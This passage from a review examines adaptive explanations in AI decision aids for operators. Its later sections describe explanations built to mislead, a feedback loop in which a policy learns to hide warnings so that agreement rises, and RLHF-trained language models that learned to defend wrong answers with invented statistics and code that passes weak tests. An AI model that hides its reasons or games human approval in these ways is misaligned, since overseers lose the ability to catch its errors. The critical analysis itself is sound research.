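Suppose an invented tree checks the pressure first and then the water level. If the pressure is normal, it recommends adding water when the level is low and raising a rod otherwise. A participant facing normal pressure and low water decides to raise the rod. C-XAI might cite the pressure, which is a true reason for the AI's advice but is also compatible with the participant's choice. A-XAI would cite the water level, which is why the AI's advice differs from that choice. Both explanations are faithful, since each reports a check that the AI made.

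This is an attractive way to adapt because the system can use the person's own choice to identify the relevant reason, without an uncertain estimate of their mental state. It did change what people heard. In the computer group, for example, 22% of classical explanations were about temperature, compared with 7% of adaptive ones, while the share about water rose from 19% to 30%.

Participants had 30 minutes to learn the task, then ran the plant as well as they could for 10 minutes and took a written test. During training, those who used the computer decided faster with A-XAI than with C-XAI (p = 0.02), and so took more actions. They were also faster in the 10-minute assessment (p < 0.001). But they did no better on the written test, where the researchers had expected adaptive explanations to help. With the robot, speeds and test results were similar for both kinds of explanation.

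It is less clear whether the faster decisions were better. Matarese and colleagues write in their discussion that the A-XAI group produced more energy in both training and assessment, but in their results they report no difference in the assessment measures except speed. The safer conclusion is that A-XAI reduced the time spent with the computer but did not reliably improve performance.

The people who worked alone scored higher on the written test than both computer groups and the robot group with A-XAI, especially on questions about what an action would do in a given situation. They also damaged the plant more often during training. Matarese and colleagues think they learned how the plant worked by exploring, while the others followed expert advice without much thought. However, the groups performed similarly when they ran the plant in the assessment.

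The computer group took part in Germany and the other two groups in Italy, which complicates the comparison. Prior knowledge of nuclear power did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.078), but the groups were small enough that the test could have missed a difference. People working alone also didn't have to wait for spoken answers, so they had time for more actions.

The finding suggests that even a well-chosen explanation can hinder trainee operators if it arrives before they have tried something and seen what happens. For qualified operators, the speed gain may matter more. But the AI in this study gave consistently good advice, so the experiment can't show whether participants would also have accepted wrong advice faster.

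### Plan explanations that suit the reader

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that adjusts explanations of plans for teams of robots and people. In one plan, three robots and a worker share jobs such as plumbing and electrical installation on a construction site. COMPASS chooses the explanation's level of detail, tone and format to suit an AI expert, a domain expert (in finance or administration) or a non-expert. It puts these choices into a prompt, and a language model writes the explanation.

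COMPASS uses a POMDP, as Akash and colleagues did, with attention and understanding as the hidden states. It assumes that another system will estimate these. It then chooses the options that readers are most likely to accept, using this formula to value each one:

*utility* = 5 + 15 × *κ* × *r*^0.88

Here *r* is the estimated chance that this type of reader accepts the option, calculated as (acceptances + 1) ÷ (acceptances + rejections + 2). The factor *κ* (kappa) is 1 if the option suits the reader's mental state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't.

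In the researchers' demonstration, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraph form 29 times and rejected them 8 times. This gives an *r* of 0.77 and, if the format suits the reader, a utility of 16.9. After further feedback, the totals were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, which lowered *r* to 0.38 and the utility to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. The calculation shows how feedback changes the format, but not whether readers rejected the paragraph format or something in the plan being explained.

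Vázquez and colleagues then ran two surveys. In the first, 32 people read an explanation designed for their profile, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and received a new version. Of the 96 ratings of these features in the construction case, 40 rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell. Among the four domain experts, seven ratings fell and three rose. Since participants had asked for the changes themselves, the survey tested an adaptable explanation more than an adaptive one. The lower ratings also show that people don't always like what they ask for, which is a problem for any system that learns from stated preferences.

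Most participants said the new version helped them understand the plan better. But they had already read one explanation of the same plan, and rereading the first version might also have helped.

In the second survey, five academics with a computer science background read all the explanations and guessed the intended reader of each. Their answers matched the intended profile 49.8% of the time in the construction case, compared with about 33% for random guesses among the three profiles, and 62.4% of the time in a second case about farming. Results varied widely between explanations, and non-expert versions were the hardest to recognise in both cases. None of the five had a background in finance, so they judged the texts for finance staff without being the intended readers.

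An explanation can be recognisably tailored to its reader without improving their decisions. A finance manager could read a text that discusses costs and avoids technical terms, recognise that it was written for them, and still approve a bad plan. A plain explanation that suits everyone might lead to excellent decisions even if nobody could tell who it was written for.

In a direct test, managers would approve or reject several plans, some with less than the 95% chance of success that the construction project requires. Tailoring would have improved their decisions if they rejected more of the inadequate plans after a tailored explanation than after the best fixed one, and still approved the adequate ones. Vázquez and colleagues did not measure such decisions.

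### Tutoring hints that show their explanation first

Adaptive explanations help most in teaching. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, worked with a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint problems. It gives hints when a student seems to need them and explains over several pages why and how it chose each one.

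The participants were students with a low need for cognition and low conscientiousness. Earlier research had found that students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations, while those with low conscientiousness learned more when explanations were available. The 16 students in the control group had to click a button to see the explanation. For the other 20, the first page of the explanation opened at the same time as the hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they tried to close it within 27 seconds.

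The students who saw the explanation automatically looked at it for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the control group. Their learning gain (the improvement between tests as a share of the maximum possible change) was 0.7, compared with 0.2 (p < 0.001). They also reported a better general understanding of the hints. The message probably contributed little, because seven of the ten students who received it closed the explanation anyway.

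This is encouraging evidence that the timing of an explanation can matter, but it doesn't show that adapting to personality works. The researchers compared two fixed designs using only students who had the targeted traits, and the program did not detect anyone's traits. Opening the explanation automatically might also help students without those traits, in which case the best design would be to do it for everyone. The earlier research gives some reason to doubt this, since highly conscientious students learned more from hints without explanations. To find out, Bahel and colleagues would need to test both designs on students with and without the targeted traits.

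The result also may not apply to live control, where 34 seconds of reading could use up the time operators have to act. A similar design could still suit simulator training, where new operators may not realise that an explanation would help them.

### Comparing the trials

Mohammed (2025) makes a much broader claim in *Adaptive Explainable AI*, a study whose 150 participants included novices, intermediates and experts. According to the abstract, adaptive explanations improved understanding by 27%, trust calibration by 19% and decision accuracy by 22% compared with static ones. This would be the most direct support for adapting to expertise, but the abstract doesn't name the task or explain how Mohammed measured these outcomes or chose the static explanations. It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative. A 22% improvement would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 73% if it is relative,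 or to 82% if it is in percentage points. Without these details, the figures can't count as evidence here, so the table omits them.

None of the trials in the table shows an adaptive explanation producing better decisions than the best fixed one. Akash and colleagues came closest to a fair test because they compared their policies with good fixed displays and included wrong advice. The adaptive explanations in the nuclear plant study saved time compared with a fixed way of choosing reasons, but only with the computer and only with good advice.

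| Trial | Participants | What adapted | Comparison | Outcome | Did it include wrong AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | 197 online workers in the two groups that tested the policies | Amount of evidence shown with a robot's advice | Fixed medium and high transparency | A compromise between speed and accuracy; fixed high transparency gave the best decisions | Yes, 30% of recommendations |
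| Wen and colleagues | 8 licensed pilots | Form and content of checklist tips, based on brain activity | Checklist alone, and tips in random forms | More optimal working memory readings; no clear time saving; more errors than with the checklist alone | No, the system gave task instructions |
| Matarese and colleagues | 55 non-experts, 11 of whom worked alone | Which reason the AI gave, based on the participant's own choice | Reasons chosen by overall importance, and no AI help | Faster decisions with the computer; no gain in knowledge | No, the AI was an expert |
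| Vázquez and colleagues | 32 survey participants, and 5 academics who guessed the intended reader | Detail, tone and format of plan explanations | Each participant's first explanation; random guessing | Mixed ratings; 49.8% of guesses correct in the construction case | No, participants made no decisions about the plans |
| Bahel and colleagues | 36 students with two targeted traits | Whether the explanation opened automatically, set by the researchers | Explanation behind a button | Learning gain of 0.7 compared with 0.2 | No, the study did not test responses to wrong hints |

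## Should operators choose the level of explanation themselves?

An adaptable explanation doesn't need the sensors and operator models that adaptive designs rely on, because the operator decides when to see more. A controller dealing with an engine failure can keep the display to two lines and open the full reasoning once the sector is quiet. This works only if people ask for the reasons when they need them. Letting people choose did not improve their decisions in the two experiments that test the idea most directly.

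### The case for choice

One argument for letting operators choose is that they are responsible for the decision, so it seems wrong for the interface to remove evidence and leave them to answer for what follows. *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) puts designs that let the operator make the changes at the forefront of human-automation teaming, although that review is about how much of the work the automation does rather than how much it explains.

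Letting operators choose also makes the display predictable. The people Öberg interviewed disliked screens that rearrange themselves, but an operator who clicks on a panel expects it to open. Operators also know things that no sensor picks up, for example that they have just returned from leave or that they expect a rush of arrivals in ten minutes.

The third argument is that operators may read the reasons for advice more carefully when they ask for them than when the screen always shows them. People attend to information according to how useful they expect it to be, and someone who has just asked for the reasons presumably expects them to be useful. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) set out to test this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. They expected people who chose the level of detail to use advice more accurately, including by rejecting more of the wrong advice.

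### The case against it

Deciding whether to look at an explanation takes effort, and reading it takes more. People tend to avoid mental effort, so operators may accept advice without opening the evidence that would contradict it. To choose well, they also have to judge how hard the case is and how well they can handle it alone, and they may get this wrong.

The most serious problem is that an operator who is confident but wrong doesn't ask for an explanation. A controller who has made the same mistake as the AI sees no reason to doubt its advice, and most of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed saw no need for explanations when they agreed with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure confidence, so how often this happens is unknown.

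### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

In each of 150 missions, undergraduates decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better vehicle depended on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would need. The importance of these three factors varied between missions, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores on them. A tool called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right on 80% of missions. The students knew it was highly reliable but not perfect.

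The display had two transparency levels:

- Low transparency showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each score.
- High transparency also showed which vehicle it considered better on each score. Bar charts listed the route conditions it had included and how much each one had changed the result.

When the Recommender was wrong, it had left out a route condition, got its effect wrong, or both. High transparency showed the evidence on the screen. For example, the rain symbol might be missing from the chart, or the number above it might be wrong. Some correct recommendations contained a smaller error of the same kind, so students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

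Every student used low transparency, high transparency and an adaptable version that let them choose between the two. In the first experiment, they studied each mission for six seconds without seeing the vehicles' scores or the advice, rated its difficulty, and then chose a transparency level. In the second, the advice appeared immediately with low transparency, and they could click for more detail at any point. Disagreement with the advice could prompt students to open the detail only in the second experiment, yet they chose to see it on a similar share of missions in both.

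| Measure | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with high transparency chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Students who always chose it | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| Hit rate (correct advice accepted) | 0.88 with low, 0.92 with high, 0.91 with choice | Higher with high (p < 0.001) and with choice (p = 0.02) than with low |
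| Correct rejection rate | No clear difference (p = 0.09) | No clear difference |
| Sensitivity | No clear difference | No clear difference (p = 0.07) |
| Response bias (negative means leaning towards agreement) | −0.30 with low, −0.48 with high, −0.42 with choice | Borderline overall (p = 0.050) |
| Time for correct decisions | No clear difference (p = 0.10) | Faster with high than with low (p = 0.01); choice not clearly different from either |
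| Workload | Higher with choice than in the fixed block (p = 0.02) | Borderline overall (p = 0.050) |

Students left the detail closed on more than half of the missions, even though it appeared without delay and added little clutter. In the first experiment, they opened it on missions they had rated 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they left it closed.

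The stated risk of a mission made no clear difference to how often students chose high transparency. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones (p = 0.10), although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that this was because the stakes felt small, since the same incentive had led people in an earlier study to check advice more.

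This is a problem for any design that relies on operators to request explanations. An easy decision can still have severe consequences if it goes wrong, and a decision can look easy when the advice is wrong. For example, a mission was simple to work out when one score mattered far more than the others, but the Recommender could still have missed the rain that affected that score.

In the first experiment, workload was higher in the adaptable block even though it had only half as many missions as the fixed one. The second experiment measured workload more precisely, after every mission, and found no clear increase. The first experiment also made students choose a transparency level before every mission, while the second gave them a button they could ignore, which may be a less tiring way to offer the choice.

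### Agreeing more without judging better

With about 40 correct recommendations in every 50 missions, a rise in the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.92 means that a student accepts one or two more of them. But someone who read nothing and simply agreed more often would also have a higher hit rate. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates better judgement from a greater readiness to agree:

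*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well someone tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Response bias, *c*, is zero for someone who leans neither way and negative for someone who leans towards accepting recommendations.

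In the first experiment, students who could see more, whether or not they had asked for it, were more ready to agree but not clearly better at judging when they should. Response bias (*c*) moved from −0.30 with low transparency to −0.42 with choice and −0.48 with high transparency, while sensitivity (*d*′) showed no clear change. Correct rejection rates were highest with low transparency and lowest with high transparency, but the differences were not significant.

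Two imaginary operators show how this can happen. Their hit rates match the experiment's, but the false alarm rates are invented:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* | Correct decisions in 50 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.70 | −0.33 | 42.2 |
| Operator B | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.71 | −0.55 | 43.0 |

Operators A and B are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but B accepts advice more often and makes more correct decisions because most of the advice is right. In 50 missions, B accepts 1.6 more correct recommendations than A and 0.8 more wrong ones. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, A is the safer operator. That is likely in air traffic control, where accepting a wrong turn can bring two aircraft too close together, while rejecting a correct one may only mean a longer route.

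The form of the explanation may partly account for the students' results. Students could confirm good advice by matching the symbols on the chart to those on the map, but to catch an overlooked condition they had to notice that a symbol was missing, which is harder. A list of the route conditions that the Recommender had left out might help more than a longer account of those it had included, but a system can't list a condition it failed to detect.

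### Reasons for caution

Choosing to see more information can help only if the information itself helps. In the first experiment, the extra information did not clearly improve sensitivity even when everyone received it. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that this was because the six-second preview might have given students some of the benefit in advance, and because the fixed block mixed low and high transparency at random, which might have stopped them from developing a routine for reading the charts. The second experiment removed the preview and gave each display its own block, but choice still did not clearly improve sensitivity.

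To see whether these results were unusual, the researchers pooled the differences between fixed high and fixed low transparency across six experiments, including these two, that used the same or very similar tasks. The analysis gave more weight to more precise experiments and allowed the true effect to vary between experiments. On average, high transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload, and raised trust and usability ratings. It did not improve correct rejection rates, so the gain in sensitivity came from people accepting more good advice. It also increased people's bias towards agreeing with the advice.

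The pooled analysis covers only fixed displays, but it weakens the case for letting operators choose, because a designer could simply show everyone the detail. The last block of the second experiment also favoured more detail. Among students who had practised on the first two blocks, those with fixed high transparency had better sensitivity than those with fixed low transparency (*d* = 0.60, a medium-sized effect) and made correct decisions faster. Those with a choice did not differ clearly from either group. With only about 30 students per group, these comparisons can't establish that choice is worse than fixed high transparency.

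It's also unclear whether the students chose badly. They tended to open the detail on harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would mix the effect of the detail with that of mission difficulty. Some may have been right to leave it closed. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) links the value of transparency to a person's ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore distractions, so someone who finds that hard may gain little from three more charts.

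The participants were students who were still improving at the task. Experienced operators might know better when to look at an explanation, or might be more confident and look less. They would also have other work to do, which the experiments left out.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance, to help them decide when to ask for more explanation. This is worth testing, but *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that trust calibration feedback, a related way to help people judge their reliance on advice, did not make their use of the advice more accurate, whereas higher transparency did.

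### Earlier evidence on explanations on demand

An earlier experiment looks more favourable to choice. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups doing a task with uncrewed vehicles. One group requested information when they wanted it, and the other stepped through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, the group that could choose opened the detail on 68% of trials, decided faster and reported more trust, and the two groups were similarly accurate.

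Some of that advantage comes from comparing choice with a compulsory sequence, because people who can skip pages will usually finish sooner than people who have to click through every page. The experiment therefore shows that a compulsory sequence wastes time, but not that choice beats a single screen showing all the information, which is the comparison that Tatasciore and colleagues made. In another supervision task, *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction with the explanations between a baseline and explanations on demand.

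### A safe default with optional depth

An interface can give operators partial control over the explanation by starting with a sensible default and letting them change it, as layered displays do. The default matters a great deal because some people never change it. In the second experiment, the adaptable display started with low transparency, and almost a quarter of the students never saw anything else in that block.

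The pooled results favour showing the detailed explanation by default and letting operators hide it. Operators who never change the setting would then see the better-supported version. Neither experiment tested this design, and busy operators might hide the detail once and forget about it. The interface could show it again for each new high-risk decision, since the students did not choose the level of detail according to risk.

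### Suggestions the operator can refuse

The system can also propose a change and leave the decision to the operator. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, although their system adapted the division of work rather than the explanation. The aviators tracked a moving target, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched warning lights. When a model predicted that they had too much to do, the system either suggested automating one of the tasks or took one over without asking.

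Aviators who could refuse automation understood the situation better. On a scale from 0 to 1, their comprehension scores averaged 0.85 without a panel explaining the automation and 0.82 with one, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the system took over by itself. However, one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated, and people who had worked the switches themselves would remember that. Aviators who could refuse also did worse on questions about the current state of the displays, scoring 0.51 without the panel and 0.60 with it, compared with 0.62 and 0.66 when the system took over. Considering each suggestion may have taken their attention away from the screen, although overall workload did not differ clearly (p = 0.205).

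In this experiment, aviators in the forced condition couldn't take a task back, so the results don't show whether asking first is better than acting and allowing a veto.

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the explanatory panel only on demand or in selected phases of flight because they conclude that it increased workload and weakened situation awareness. Their published averages don't fit the conclusion about situation awareness well. On questions about what would happen next, aviators scored 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and only 0.21 and 0.36 without it. The study is better evidence for letting operators refuse a change than for hiding explanations until they ask.

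A tool that suggests explanations could reach confident operators who would never ask for one. A grid tool might mark its advice with "storm forecast changed two minutes ago" and offer the reasoning, which the engineer could open or dismiss. But the tool must be able to detect that a case deserves a second look. If it misses a failed line and assigns high confidence to its answer, nothing will trigger a suggestion. Operators would also learn to dismiss suggestions that appear frequently.

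### Settings agreed before a shift

Operators could instead decide in advance what they want to see in different conditions. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. What it should communicate depends on what they have delegated to it. A controller who has told a tool to handle routine altitude requests might want to hear only about exceptions, but might want full reasons whenever the tool proposes a turn.

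A controller and a supervisor could agree in advance that the display will show full reasons in light traffic and only two lines when the sector holds more than twelve aircraft. The system would make the change during the shift, but the controller would know what to expect, having chosen the rule at a quieter time. A crew could also agree on the same settings so that colleagues see the same explanation.

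The weakness of choosing settings before a shift is that operators have to predict what they will need. A rule that shortens explanations when there are many aircraft would do so in a busy but routine hour, but also in an unfamiliar emergency, when the reasons matter more. Operators therefore still need a way to override the rule, and have to notice when it no longer fits. Miller's case for delegation rests on argument rather than experiment, so whether settings made before a shift lead to better decisions than a fixed display remains untested.

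## Can adaptation make explanations persuasive instead of accurate?

An interface could learn from operators' reactions instead of asking them to predict what they will need. It would log which explanations they rate highly, or which ones they see before accepting the advice, and show more of those. But an operator may accept advice either because the explanation helped them see that the advice was right or because it left out the reason to doubt it, and the log would not show which.

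### Simplifying and persuading

Suppose an AI tool recommends turning an aircraft left rather than right, mainly because of a third aircraft nearby and partly because the left route is shorter. A controller with five seconds to read may have time for only one reason. A display that shows only the third aircraft is simplified but still faithful, because it keeps the factor that mattered most. Now suppose the display shows only the shorter route, because controllers accept more advice when it mentions saving fuel. The information is still true, but it misleads the controller about why the tool chose left.

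Whether an adaptation is reasonable depends on why it changes the content. It's reasonable to leave out the third aircraft because the controller has already acknowledged it, but not because mentioning it makes controllers hesitate.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) made an early version of this distinction. A "descriptive" explanation matches the AI model as closely as its format allows, while a "persuasive" one matches it less closely to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. The persuasive category is broad and includes cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it, which is often harmless.

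Herman worries about researchers judging explanations by whether people understand and trust them, because people tend to understand and trust what matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that matches them can eventually score better than one that accurately describes the AI. Other researchers then copy the designs that scored well, and the bias spreads without anyone intending it.

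One of Herman's proposals is to include the user's expectations openly in the calculation that produces the explanation, so that designers can control their influence. The extra term is:

*C* × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

*C* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a tool calculates that two aircraft will pass five miles apart, while the controller expects seven. If the designer adds this term to the squared difference between the explanation and the AI's own figure, the explanation with the lowest total gives five miles when *C* is 0, about 5.7 when it is 0.5 and six when it is 1. The figure would therefore become less accurate as the controller's confidence in their own judgement rose.

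Herman's other, safer proposal is for the system to first produce the most faithful explanation it can, then adapt it in a separate step. *Personalized explanation in machine learning* (2019) points out that researchers can measure fidelity in the same way for tailored and untailored explanations, so a designer can compare the two to see how much the tailoring reduced accuracy. Herman's paper is an argument and reports no experiment.

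### A misleading explanation that matched the AI

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that an explanation built around people's preferences can hide a serious problem. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant an AI model should use to advise on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates.

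They also produced three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the model. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
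| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading explanations could match the model so well because a combination of other facts about people can correlate with race and stand in for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect, using an example in which two measurements always rise and fall together.

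A process plant could have the same problem with two pressure sensors that have always given the same reading. If the AI uses sensor B but the explanation refers to sensor A, the explanation predicts the AI's output perfectly until sensor B fails, which is when the operator most needs to know which sensor the AI depends on. An explanation can therefore match the AI's output closely without being faithful, and this limitation also applies to the simplified rules in Yin and colleagues' control framework.

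The researchers set out to mislead people, and only about ten students saw each version. The students also judged a whole model with no time limit, whereas an operator judges one recommendation at a time. The experiment shows that a tailored explanation can lead people to trust an AI more than they should, but it doesn't show that an adaptive interface would produce such an explanation by itself.

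### How a policy could learn to hide doubts

An adaptation policy could get there without any intention to mislead, through a feedback loop:

1. The interface shows an explanation and logs the operator's rating, or whether they accept the advice.
2. The policy estimates which kinds of content raise ratings or agreement.
3. Warnings and counter-evidence score badly, because their purpose is to make operators reject some of the advice.
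4. The policy shows them less often.
5. Agreement rises, and managers conclude that the explanations have improved.

The loop also makes its own mistakes harder to detect, because once operators rarely see a warning, the log contains few cases from which to judge how useful the warning was.

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong (all the numbers are invented):

| | With counter-evidence | Without counter-evidence |
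|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 810 of 900 | 864 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agreement with the AI | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 20% |
| Correct decisions overall | 87.0% | 88.4% |

A policy that earns a reward for agreement would drop the counter-evidence, and operators would accept twice as many wrong recommendations.

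Some designs already learn from which explanations readers accept. COMPASS, which explains plans to different readers, rates each option by how often readers have accepted it. This matters more for the level of detail than for tone, because a shorter explanation may leave out doubts.

The trust model that Akash and colleagues fitted to their search missions creates a similar incentive. When the robot recommends light armour after a correct recommendation, the low-transparency display, which shows only the recommendation, is the most likely of the three displays to keep a high-trust participant in that state. Participants in that state agree with the robot 97.87% of the time, so a policy that maximised agreement would hide the danger bar and the thermal images. Yet participants need this evidence to decide well when the robot recommends light armour. Those who see only the recommendation do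 better on average if they ignore it.

Akash and colleagues did not build a policy that rewards agreement, so this is a prediction from their model, and operators in a control room might react differently.

### Rewarding correct decisions

Rewarding correct decisions instead largely removes the incentive to hide the images. Akash and colleagues did this by penalising lost time, and their policies gave trusting participants more evidence about light-armour recommendations.

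However, their policies still use the display to influence trust. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the policy that weights decisions and speed equally always acts to increase trust. If the participant seems doubtful, it chooses medium transparency because that display is the most likely to turn low trust into high trust, not because of what it reveals about the building. Increasing trust usually helps, because following heavy-armour advice is much quicker on average than rejecting it.

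The reward also depends on the designers' estimate of how reliable the robot is. If they overestimate it, a reward meant for correct decisions can end up rewarding agreement. Akash and colleagues assume that designers know the reliability in advance, and use the true figure of 70%. If designers had believed that the robot was right 90% of the time, they would have expected following light-armour advice to take 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. The same reward would then have favoured displays that kept people agreeing with that advice, although following it would actually have taken 9 seconds on average.

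A policy could correct such a mistake by learning from actual outcomes, but in operational control the right answer often becomes known late or not at all. If a controller turns an aircraft and it passes safely, nobody finds out whether it would also have passed safely without the turn. In a slow process, the effect of a bad setting may not appear until the next shift. Accidents and near misses eventually reveal some wrong decisions, but unnecessary actions may never be discovered. Agreement can be measured immediately after every decision, so it is tempting to train the policy on that instead.

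Even if the right answers were known perfectly, the reward would have to reflect how much more harm accepting wrong advice can do than rejecting correct advice. In the invented example, removing the counter-evidence would earn a higher reward if every correct decision counted equally, because it raises the share of correct decisions from 87.0% to 88.4%.

### Trust ratings as a guide

Ratings are no safer than agreement as a measure of success. Higher trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the system too little, and people may give higher ratings to a system that tells them less. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, had 44 people set up simulated computer networks with an AI teammate. The participant connected the cables while the AI configured the devices. In reality, the AI was a researcher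 following a script. Each participant worked with two versions:

- The less explainable teammate only announced when it was starting and finishing a task.
- The more explainable teammate also displayed the commands it used and explained why it used them.

Participants rated the less explainable teammate as more trustworthy (1.96 compared with 1.77, p = 0.04) and more competent (1.84 compared with 1.67, p = 0.02). Their reported understanding of the teammate's actions did not differ clearly between the two conditions (p = 0.19). Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the extra messages may have overloaded people during the task. A policy that learned from these ratings would explain less, although the teammate's ability had not changed.

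One of the three trust questions asked whether participants agreed that they "did not feel the need to monitor" the AI. An explanation that encouraged people to check the AI's work would therefore lower its trust score, even if the checking was useful.

The result needs replication. The differences are less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the study did not test whether participants could catch an AI mistake. The averages are also oddly low. On the published scale, 1 means "strongly disagree", so participants generally disagreed that either teammate was trustworthy or competent. If the scores ran in the other direction, the finding would reverse.

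In a study of driving, by contrast, participants trusted the most transparent system most. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), describes a controller for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If the car always gives way, drivers learn to block it. BAIT estimates how strongly the driver believes the car will give way, and chooses manoeuvres partly for their effect on this belief.

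The controller has three modes. The transparent mode drives predictably, while the influence mode is deliberately hard to predict, which makes drivers more cautious. The adaptive mode alternates between these two, switching to the influence mode when fewer than 60% of the last five merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 20 merges with each mode. Their median trust on a seven-point scale was 5 for the transparent mode, 3 for the adaptive mode and 2 for pure influence. But the adaptive mode showed no clear difference from pure influence in how much it held drivers back (p = 0.811). Switching modes recovered some trust without giving up influence. A trust survey alone would therefore show an improvement over pure influence, although the car was changing people's behaviour about as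 much.

BAIT shows that a working system can estimate a person's belief and act to change it. An explanation policy could use the same design to choose words instead of steering. BAIT offers no direct evidence about explanations, though, because it doesn't explain anything and the drivers it influences don't supervise the car. Mun and colleagues have an understandable reason to influence drivers who would otherwise never let the car merge. But an operator's job is to overrule the AI when it is wrong, and a system that shifts the operator's beliefs towards agreement makes that harder.

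### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write new arguments as well as choose between existing explanations, so it has more ways to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training models for approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic substitute for the human ratings.

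In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the models before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
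|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 percentage points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 percentage points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 percentage points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators' correct rejection rate fell from 59% to 35%. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the drop.

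The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They selected quotations that supported their choice, invented convincing statistics and contradicted themselves less often. The programming model was rewarded for passing tests like the few simple ones people tended to write, and its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator tried. An explanation policy that learned from approval could similarly become accurate on the details operators usually check without improving on the rest.

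When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports changing the reward, but both tasks had known answers.

The models were small and are now several generations old. Newer ones may argue more convincingly but also make fewer mistakes, so we can't apply the percentages to a current system. The evaluators were not operators, and the training did not adapt the models to individual people. The incentive to look correct when approval is the reward still applies.

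Recent work asks whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful in the first place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive while missing what influenced the output. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Two of these tests show what they can and can't establish:

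- *RFEval* (2026) substitutes different reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. If neither does, the stated reasoning probably did not determine the answer. The reasoning and answer must also be consistent with each other.
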